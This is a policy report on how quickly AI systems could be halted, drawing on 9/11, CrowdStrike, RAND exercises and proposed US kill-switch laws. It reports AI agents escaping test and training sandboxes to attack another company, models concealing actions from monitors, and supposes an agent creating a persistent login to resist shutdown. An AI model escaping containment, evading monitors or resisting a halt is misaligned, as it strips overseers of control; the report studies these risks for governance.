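| 10:03 | United Airlines Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 12:15 pm | The airspace over the 48 mainland states is clear |

The FAA ordered aircraft to land 80 minutes after the first recognised hijacking. Pilots and controllers then took two and a half hours to land more than 4,500 aircraft. They started before the advisory suspending operations across the national airspace was issued. According to Dwyre (2021), in *Shutting Down the Sky*, it went out at 11:06, 81 minutes after the order to land.

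Attribution was difficult because controllers at each regional centre could see only part of what was happening. Boston Center's staff had to replay a garbled radio transmission before they could confirm, at 9:05, that a hijacker on Flight 11 had said "planes" in the plural. Controllers in Indianapolis lost Flight 77 from their screens and assumed it had crashed, because they didn't know about the other hijackings. It flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes. At 9:21, 35 minutes after Flight 11 had hit the tower, the FAA told the military that the plane was still in the air, and fighters took off to look for it.

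The decision went faster because people below the top were willing to make it. A manager at the Command Center asked FAA headquarters whether to stop all take-offs. The 9/11 Commission found that the Command Center gave the order while executives were still discussing the question. The center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land after seeing television reports of the Pentagon crash. AINonline (2007) credits the ban on take-offs to the FAA's head, Jane Garvey, acting on the Transportation Secretary's word. The Commission's version is probably more reliable, because its staff interviewed controllers and worked from recordings.

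Requests for military help went through a longer chain that morning, and it worked much less well. Under the rules for hijackings, FAA headquarters had to ask the Pentagon for an escort, and the Pentagon needed approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. At 9:49 the Command Center told headquarters that somebody would have to decide whether to send fighters, and the official replied that "everybody just left the room". Permission to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the responsible air defence unit at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last of them had crashed.

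The order to land also came too late to stop the hijackers. Three of their aircraft had already crashed, and the fourth crashed 18 minutes later, after passengers fought back. But the FAA grounded everyone as a precaution, when nobody there knew that only four planes had been hijacked. Kraus, the agency's historian, writes in *Looking Back on 9/11* that staff received numerous reports of other hijacked planes and a false rumour of a bomb at the State Department.

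### Why it worked

A single organisation, the FAA, controlled the traffic. Its 22 regional centres coordinated closely with its Command Center, and no airline had to agree before its aircraft landed. Controllers were already talking to the pilots by radio, so they could pass on the order in a sentence. The pilots held FAA licences and were used to following controllers' instructions. The FAA also had an operations centre staffed day and night, which quickly set up a conference call with the airlines, other agencies and the White House.

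Above all, everyone understood that stopping meant landing. The order was unprecedented, but pilots land routinely and practise diverting to another airport. Limited fuel also helped, because every aircraft would have had to land within hours anyway.

Verifying the grounding was unusually easy. Garvey (2001), in *FAA Administrator Jane Garvey's Remarks at AOPA 2001*, recalled watching thousands of aircraft gradually disappear from an electronic map of the country. Even so, the FAA had trouble settling on how many aircraft had been in the air. According to AINonline, early estimates were 4,300, Garvey told Congress 4,873, and a later FAA statement put the number at 4,546.

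Civilian AI has few of these advantages. Nobody has a record of where all the agents are running, most deployers don't need a licence to use one, and no operator is in contact with them all. An agent can also run for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The nearest equivalent to landing is handing the work back to people, which is safe only if they still know how to do it.

The map also depended partly on cooperation. Controllers mainly followed a signal each aircraft sent out, and the hijackers switched it off on three of the four airliners. So the FAA could see the thousands of aircraft that were obeying it much better than the few that were not. A halt aimed at an agent hiding from its operators would probably face the same problem.

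Reopening US airspace in September 2001 took longer than closing it. Some diverted flights could continue the day after the closure under tighter security, and the government reopened the airspace case by case from 11 am on 13 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001). Washington's Reagan National Airport stayed closed until 4 October.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

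Aircraft that had landed were safe and could fly again, but computers that crashed because of a faulty security update in July 2024 were much harder to restore.

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and it often sends that software new instructions about what to look for. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a file with an error that made Windows crash. A bug in an automatic check let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were unaffected.

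In those 78 minutes the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines (TechTarget, 2024), but the crashes significantly disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because many crashed again at each restart before they could download the correction. Technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

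The developer in the running example could similarly restore the old version in an hour or two, but its customers could then spend days checking what their agents had already done. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. An AI developer that did the same might discover a fault while only one of the four organisations had the new version.

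### How the other cases compare

The times given in earlier sections cover different stages, so they are not directly comparable. For example, a grid coordinator's one-minute phone call only transmits an order, while the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude were spent almost entirely on carrying one out.

| Case | Time | Stage measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian medical portal, 2026 | 54 days | Detect |
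| GPT-4o's flattering update, 2025 | About 2 days, then about 24 hours | Detect, then execute |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | 15 minutes to an alert; about 2.5 hours to a stop | Detect; detect to execute |
| Knight Capital's trading software, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Detect to execute |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | 9 days from the first intrusion | Detect and attribute |
| Airbus A320 software, 2025 | 29 days, then about 3 days | Attribute and decide, then execute |
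| Osprey fleet, 2023 | 7 days | Attribute and decide |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash | Attribute and decide |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | 22 days | Decide |
| Stock market circuit-breaker | Automatic once prices fall far enough | Decide to execute |
| Grid operating instruction | Under a minute | Transmit |
| California's order to keep robotaxis out of an area | 2 minutes allowed | Transmit |
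| NERC alert to utilities | Usually within an hour | Transmit |
| SolarWinds directive, 2020 | Sunday night to noon on Monday | Transmit to verify |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Under 5 hours | Transmit and execute |
| Egypt's internet, 2011 | About an hour | Execute |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 1 day | Execute |
| Coreflood, 2011 | About 10 days for most of the drop in signals | Execute |
| Removal of Claude from the Pentagon, 2026 | More than 7 months | Execute |
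| US air traffic, 2001 | 80 minutes, then 2.5 hours | Detect to decide, then transmit to verify |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes, then about 6 days to reach 97% | Detect to execute, then recovery |
| Most serious medical device recalls | 632 working days on average | Execute and verify |

Transmitting a halt order is nearly always quick. Executing it can also be quick when one company controls the system and can switch it off centrally, but it takes longer when many people have to act separately or when users need a substitute first. In the AI incidents, most of the longest delays came from detection and attribution, so an official with full legal powers could still have lost days waiting to learn what had happened.

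These cases are not a random sample. In the quick ones, the owner tended to cooperate, and none involved stopping AI systems that several developers had built independently and that were in use in several industries at once.

### What RAND's exercises found about the decision

The decision stage is the hardest to measure because no government has yet faced an AI emergency on this scale. RAND has therefore been running "Day After AGI" exercises, named for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By October 2025 the project had held 52 sessions across nine scenarios, according to RAND's Girven, who works on it.

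*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents were acting without human control and spreading around the world.

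In the first half, participants could not agree on a response without knowing who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Doing both would be very difficult. They identified some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

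Participants in all four sessions doubted that the United States could shut down AI systems on a large scale. They wanted to stop only the riskiest ones but didn't know which those were or how to disconnect them, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They thought the government needed to plan targeted shutdowns with the companies that make and run the systems before any crisis began. In one session, participants pointed out that the AI agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks officials would use to send their orders.

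Fear of another attack pushed participants towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. This suggests that if attribution is slow, officials may delay for days or halt far too much because they don't know the cause.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how fast they would act, since the organisers set the timetable. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario was also much more extreme than the running example. RAND has since run exercises in the same format in Europe, where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a more familiar starting point, in which criminals exploit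 a single government-backed model for cyberattacks.

### An estimate for the running example

The figures below illustrate how the stages add up and are not a forecast. Timing starts when the developer releases the faulty update, and the halt means restoring the old version.

In the best case, an employee at one of the four organisations notices the missing approvals and rings the developer, which checks its latest update and restores the old version without waiting for an order. In the bad case, the update goes out on a Friday night, each organisation suspects its own software, and the developer disputes the danger. Officials then have to find a legal power that lets them issue an order.

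| Stage | Best case | Bad case | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15–30 minutes | 12–48 hours | Whether anyone notices the missing approvals |
| Attribute | 15–30 minutes | 12–72 hours | Whether reports from different industries reach the developer |
| Decide | 10–20 minutes | 4–24 hours | Whether the developer agrees to act |
| Transmit | 5–15 minutes | 2–12 hours | Whether the right people answer the phone |
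| Execute | 30–60 minutes | 5–24 hours | How soon the bank's cloud provider replaces its copies |
| **Time until all four agents wait for approval** | **1 hour 15 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes** | **35 hours to 7.5 days** | |
| Verify | 1–2 hours | 1–7 days | How good the organisations' records are |
| **Total** | **2 hours 15 minutes to 4 hours 35 minutes** | **About 2.5 to 14.5 days** | |

The bank's agent determines how long execution takes because it is the last to return to the old version. The bank has to wait for its cloud provider, while the other three agents return as soon as the developer restores the old version on its own service.

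The upper end of the bad case assumes that every stage goes badly and that nobody acts until the previous stage is finished. Real organisations would probably do better, since an alarmed hospital can disconnect its agent long before anyone finds the cause. But several of the cases above took longer. The bad case allows 24 hours for the decision, while a week passed before the Navy grounded its Ospreys.

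Even in the best case, a halt would come too late for the bank, which may have only minutes, and possibly for the maintenance crew. Both need protection that doesn't depend on the developer. The bank can hold all outgoing payments as soon as one looks wrong, and the electricity company's control room can call the crew back by radio. These steps make sense whatever the cause, like the no-regret measures in RAND's exercises.

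### How much an agent can do in the meantime

If the bank's agent released a payment every 30 seconds, it would release 150 in the 75 minutes of the fastest best case. Fifty copies of the agent would release 7,500 in that time, and 210,000 in the 35 hours of the mildest bad case. Most would be ordinary payments, but the bank might have to check them all to find the ones that weren't.

An AI agent has to generate some text before each action, so it usually works more slowly than simpler software can. Knight Capital's faulty program, for example, averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second. But a company can run many agents at once, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

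An agent trying to avoid a halt can also use the time to make the halt harder. An agent acting once every ten seconds could take 90 actions in the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitoring needed to raise an alert in September 2026, and 900 before the run stopped. It might use one of those actions to create a login that still works after its operators cancel the original.

Officials can't make every stage fast enough to keep up with software. A limit the bank sets beforehand avoids this problem because it works before anyone detects a fault. If the bank's payment system released no more than 20 payments an hour without a person's approval, the 50 agents could send a few dozen in those 75 minutes instead of 7,500.

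## What would the proposed shutdown laws change?

A cap on payments protects a bank from its own agents, but it can't make a developer withdraw a faulty model. In the bad case above, the developer disputes the danger and officials may need a day to find a legal power and use it. Two bills in the US Congress address this. The House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt, while the Senate bill would require developers to build an off switch but let them decide when to use it.

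Neither bill is law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By mid-September, Everett and Gold described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in late November. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though members could then reintroduce them.

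### Who would have to obey Homeland Security

The text before the US House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must obey if it runs such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

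A cloud provider that resells a model could meet all of these tests even if it didn't develop the model. In the bank example, Homeland Security could therefore send an order directly to the company that runs the bank's copies. The software firm that sold the hospital its agent probably earns too little to qualify.

The revenue test depends on what "such technology" means. If it means the particular model, a developer could argue that the law doesn't yet cover a model released this year, because that model earned nothing last year. Fable 5 would have been exempt on that reading. The problem disappears if the phrase means a company's large models in general. CISA, which would run the scheme, could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

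The bill contains no explicit exception for open-weight models, but Lieu said that, as written, it would not affect them. He called them a difficult problem because people can change a model freely once they have downloaded it. His reading doesn't settle what would happen if a large developer ran a model as a paid service and also published its weights. The developer could switch off its own copies but not the downloaded ones, so CISA's rules would have to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Otherwise the law could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model that a large company also sells.

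### What the switch must do

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and Anadolu also list throttling a model as a requirement. The bill's text only directs CISA to consider requiring throttling and other gentler measures, such as removing a capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

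That difference matters in the running example, where the best remedy is to return customers to an earlier version. Homeland Security could probably still order this, because it may order any action proportionate to the incident. But a company that had never prepared to move its customers back might find it quicker to shut the model down, leaving the hospital and the bank without their agents.

CISA would have 90 days to write the rules on these abilities. That deadline looks optimistic, since its incident-reporting rule was still unfinished after four years. The emergency power does not appear to depend on the rules, so the Secretary might be able to order a halt before companies had to be ready for one.

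The bill doesn't require companies to test their switches. CISA would publish standards for shutting a model down, but companies could ignore them. A company would also escape punishment for a technical defect if it fixed the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September, if it repaired the switch in that time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. A switch that nobody has to test would be a good example, so regular drills would answer part of his objection at little cost.

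### An incident that "has occurred"

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
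- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If a model hid its actions from its monitors, the Secretary could order it shut down the same day, before anyone was hurt. Only the second kind of case requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as one to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

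A credible risk of harm would still not be a ground for an emergency order under the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the phrase "credible risk" appears in the passage on the graded measures that companies might have to prepare. An official who had good evidence that a model would soon cause deaths, but no incident yet, would have to persuade the developer to act or use another law.

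The Secretary also could not easily act against similar systems as a precaution, because the order goes to the company "at issue" in the incident. The FAA, by contrast, could ground every Boeing 737 MAX, including those that had flown without problems. If one developer's agents escaped through a flaw in software that its competitors also used, Homeland Security might have to wait for each competitor to have its own incident.

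### Would the incidents of 2026 have qualified?

None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, people deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because developers want tests to bring out dangerous behaviour, and they might test less if finding it could lead to a shutdown order.

But according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an internal OpenAI test. Without the exclusion, the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control.

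With the exclusion for testing, the answer depends on where a test ends. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of theirs. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to a controlled environment. OpenAI's argument fits the bill's wording better, though a judge might hesitate to treat a break-in at another company as part of a test. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

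The bill was probably not drafted in response to the attack, because its published text is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face told anyone about it. Nairametrics nevertheless presents the bill as a direct response to OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problem. Lieu's office later cited break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, which also happened during cybersecurity tests, as further reasons to pass it.

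The testing exclusion might not cover a similar escape during training, because training is not testing in the ordinary sense. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions in a training run, and its behaviour resembled what the testers saw in July.

The sponsors' other example is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" and presents the bill as the remedy. But officials were worried that people would use a jailbreak to misuse Fable 5, not that the model would act on its own. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by probing the model, which looks a lot like red-teaming. No system had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The government would have struggled to identify a covered incident, so it might still have used export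 controls even if the bill had been law.

### After the order

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users what is happening, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The bill requires the company to take these steps "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline in hours.

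The duty to warn users is one of the bill's more useful parts, because a hospital that knows its agent is about to stop can bring in extra pharmacists. But the company only has to notify users "to the extent practicable". In the running example, the developer could warn the software firm but would not know which hospitals the firm served, and the bill doesn't require the firm to pass the warning on.

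A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. If an order arrived on a Friday evening, the company might wait until the following Friday for an answer. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives the hospital and the bank no right to ask for reconsideration, although they might suffer most from a mistaken order.

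An order under the bill has no end date, unlike the emergency orders that protect the grid and the securities markets. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must do to get its model back, although Lieu had asked the Commerce Department that question about Fable 5.

A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other breaches. The maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from its models could pay it and still make money. Homeland Security must also hold a hearing before it can impose a fine. Its power to ask the Attorney General to sue is probably the stronger threat, because a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court.

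### The Senate's emergency button

A simpler bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Under the bill, called the AI Emergency Button Act, the company would decide when to use the switch. Kennedy's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable until people can no longer control it.

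On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He thought an open-ended requirement could affect search engines, medical software and much else, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He instead offered a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the offer as another cause of delay.

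The system Paul asked about resembles the hospital's agent. The duty Kennedy described falls on the seller of the advanced model, so the doctors would not have to build anything. They would still lose their software if the developer shut the model down, and a law about shutdown switches would not prepare them for that.

One objection shows little about how many senators support the bill. Sabah's *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi* reports that the bill can return to the Senate by another procedure. The Turkish newspaper also reports that the Trump administration prefers encouraging innovation to new rules that would slow AI down, so either bill might have trouble getting the president's signature.

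| | AI Kill Switch Act (House) | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a halt | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The company |
| Who must act | Large companies that host the most expensive models | Companies that sell advanced models in the United States |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred outside testing | The company's own judgement |
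| Speed | No deadline for the halt; notice and confirmation "as soon as practicable" | As fast as the company chooses |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None needed, since no official gives an order |
| Status | In committee in late November 2026 | Blocked from quick passage on 16 September 2026 |

Kennedy's bill would change less than its name suggests, because developers of hosted models can already switch them off. It would require developers to build a switch but leave its use voluntary. The bill's value would be in ensuring that the switch exists and keeps working as models get harder to control. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety cannot depend on developers' voluntary commitments alone.

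A week after the objection, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a much more drastic bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would not help with the running example, a bad update to an ordinary commercial model. The department might, because it could become the permanent body that knows which industries use which models, though it would take years to build up that knowledge.

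### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California used an executive order instead of legislation in September 2026. A governor can issue one without waiting for the legislature and can use it to direct state agencies to prepare for an AI emergency or stop using a model. An executive order generally cannot create new duties for private companies, so it cannot replace a law requiring developers to obey shutdown orders. Declaring a state of emergency gives a governor much wider powers, which Newsom used in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home. Even then, an order to an AI company would probably be challenged in court.

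In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules for protecting essential computer systems, to cover shutting down data centres. The government rejected the idea, arguing that people abroad could still develop or misuse AI models.

A power over British data centres would also be badly matched to the way organisations use AI. A British hospital's agent might run on servers in Ireland, in which case closing every data centre in Britain would leave it running. If it ran in a British data centre, closing the building would also stop the other systems there, perhaps including the hospital's patient records. Ordering the host to stop running a named model would do less damage. A power over data centres makes more sense as a last resort, for an agent whose developer can't stop it or whose model nobody can identify.

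### The running example under the House bill

If the AI Kill Switch Act were law on the evening of the faulty update, and the developer were large enough to fall under it, Homeland Security would have to classify the fault as a loss of control to use the Act, because nobody would yet know of ten deaths or $100 million in losses.

It would have a reasonable case, because the electricity company's agent works with critical infrastructure and the definition also covers "another high-stakes context", which could include a hospital pharmacy. The developer could answer that the agents were still pursuing the goals their operators gave them, such as restocking the pharmacy, and had only skipped a step. The parcel carrier's agent would be harder to describe as high-stakes, but an order against the shared model would stop the fault there too.

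An order would have different effects on the six routes by which organisations get a model:

| Route | Homeland Security order (House bill) | Company's own switch (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (electricity company, carrier) | Reaches it | Reaches it, if the developer agrees |
| Cloud provider (bank) | Reaches it through the developer, or directly if the provider is large enough | Probably reaches it, if the companies cooperate |
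| Another vendor's software (hospital) | Reaches the shared model, but not a backup from another developer | The same, if the developer agrees |
| Weights licensed for private use | Probably doesn't reach a copy that the holder keeps to itself | Only if the seller builds a switch into the copy |
| Open-weight model | Doesn't reach downloaded copies | Unreliable, since users can remove a switch |
| Model on a device | Rarely, since most such models are small | Only if the model counts as advanced and the device is online |

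The House bill would therefore reach all four organisations in the example. It would also give the government a clear legal basis, which it currently lacks, for halting a hosted American model in every industry at once. If officials had held this power in June, they could have given Anthropic a formal order sooner, provided the facts met the bill's conditions.

It would do much less for the earlier stages. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which is too long to help on the first evening. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion, and the estimates for the running example support him. In the bad case, the halt took between 35 hours and 7.5 days. Even if the law eliminated the 4–24 hours needed for a decision, the halt would still take between 31 hours and 6.5 days, because officials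 would first have to learn that something was wrong and trace it to the developer.

Neither American bill appears to require anyone to coordinate the affected industries. Under the House bill, CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But the Secretary doesn't have to consult the regulators of hospitals, banks or power companies before ordering a halt, or tell them afterwards. CISA already has contacts in those industries and would presumably use them. If it didn't, a health regulator might first hear of the halt from a hospital that could no longer order drugs.

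## Should one body hold the power to halt AI?

Under the House bill, one cabinet secretary could stop a hosted model in every industry at once. Whether any single official should hold that power is a separate question from whether AI needs an off switch. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, cites polling in which 86% of voters support requiring AI companies to be able to throttle or shut off their strongest systems, but a voter can support that without having a view on who should decide. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and what would justify it.

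The case for a single authority runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI failures will affect several industries at once.
2. Separate regulators will act too late, or will contradict one another.
3. The companies that own the systems pay for stopping them, but not for all the harm of leaving them on.
4. So somebody must be able to order all of them to stop.

The campaign group ControlAI goes furthest. In its undated essay *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, it imagines a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency who needs to "pull the plug" on several companies at once. ControlAI also wants governments to cap the computing power developers may use. The House bill's sponsors are more modest. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor, says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

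### Do the premises hold?

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* to give a reason to expect failures that cross industries. Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack, whatever safety devices engineers add. Companies are now putting fast-acting agents into systems of this kind. But no AI incident has yet done damage comparable to that of CrowdStrike's update, which was ordinary software and stopped airlines and hospitals on the same day. Perrow's argument also applies to halts, since withdrawing a model that thousands of organisations use is itself a shock to a system with little slack.

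An order to one developer can sometimes stop a failure that crosses industries. It is enough if all four organisations in the running example use that developer's model, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. The authority would need power over a handful of developers and cloud providers, not over every hospital and bank. It would need wider power only if the danger lay in several developers' models or in copies that no developer controlled.

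Separate regulators would struggle on the first evening because none of their orders would go to the developer. But a single authority would speed up only the decision, because it would have to wait for the same information about the fault.

Disagreement among regulators can also be useful. If the US Federal Aviation Administration had been the world's only aviation regulator, the Boeing 737 MAX would have kept flying for longer. This is a reason to let existing regulators keep their powers even if Congress creates a central AI regulator.

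The premise about costs is the most convincing. A developer that withdraws its model loses revenue, while patients, bank customers and the maintenance crew bear much of the harm if it doesn't. Courts can make the developer pay later, but not reliably. Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some states won't accept the defence that the AI itself was responsible. But she adds that proving who caused the harm is very complicated when a customer has adapted a vendor's model.

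Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, wants the formal authority to halt AI to sit with a public body that has technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Otherwise, he says in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*, the decision stays with companies "rewarded for shipping capability faster than anyone else".

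Officials don't bear all the consequences of their decisions either. A secretary who halts the model doesn't pay the pharmacists' overtime, but the public will blame her if she hesitates and people die. That could make her too quick to act. Or she could be too slow, as the head of the Year 2000 effort expected, because when a precaution works, people doubt it was needed.

The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion, that somebody outside the companies should be able to order developers and large cloud providers to stop a model. Lieu's comparisons fit this reading. He points out that federal agencies order contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars off the market. Each of those agencies covers certain kinds of product, so they are good precedents for withdrawing a faulty model but weak ones for commanding every industry that uses it.

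### Would a government abuse it?

Adam Thierer doubts the House bill would stop a cyber intrusion. He told Reason that officials were far more likely to misuse its powers or cause unforeseen problems. Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs thinks such misuse has already happened. He told TechRound that the government was using regulation "as a cudgel" in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and he would leave control with the developers.

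Abuse could also be commercial. When one developer's model stops, its customers go to competitors, who therefore have a reason to report dangers whether or not they are real. A halting authority would need its own engineers to test such reports before acting on them.

Supporters reply that the government already has the power and lacks only the rules. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found after the June withdrawal that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Lieu agrees, writing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." A statute with a test, a time limit and a role for a judge would be harder to abuse than an export-control letter. But the House bill appears to leave export controls in place, so an official who couldn't meet the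 bill's conditions could still send another letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to halt a model in the United States.

In April 2026 President Trump said there "should be" a kill switch for AI (Financial Express, *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI*, 2026). But on 14 September he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and said that being careful "doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry" (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). The same day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Yet his administration had two models withdrawn in June. It seems to want the president to be able to stop a model without a law that defines when he can, which would also put the power in a single authority, with fewer limits than the bill's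 sponsors propose.

The leading developers are more open to legal limits than the president is. CBN reports that after Anthropic's chief executive said development "must slow", other industry leaders quickly agreed that government-backed guardrails were needed. Anthropic had objected to the process in June, not to the idea that government could block an unsafe model. Vice President JD Vance called such requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article hostile to the administration. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford, but that concern applies poorly to the House bill, which imposes duties only on very large companies.

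Rafael Sarim Oezdemir of the retailer EZContacts trusts neither companies nor governments, and told TechRound he wanted an independent international authority with no financial interest. Such a body would avoid the conflicts of interest that companies and governments have. But the United States and China would have to let it give orders to their developers, and so far they have agreed only to set up a channel for warnings.

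### A target for attackers, and a false sense of safety

CyberScoop's commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a compulsory kill switch a backdoor. The National Security Agency's 1993 Clipper Chip encrypted calls and data but guaranteed the government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit that access. According to the commentary, other people will be able to exploit a kill switch too, and AI agents will carry this weakness into banking, power grids and water systems. The commentary acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip exposed private messages whereas a kill switch takes a system offline.

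The objection is weaker for hosted models. Their developers can already withdraw them, so attackers can already try to steal those controls. The House bill would give officials no technical access. But it would make it possible for an attacker to get the hospital's agent stopped without breaking into anything, by sending a convincing forged order from Homeland Security. Developers could guard against this by repeating the order back, as grid operators do, and by calling an official on a number they already have.

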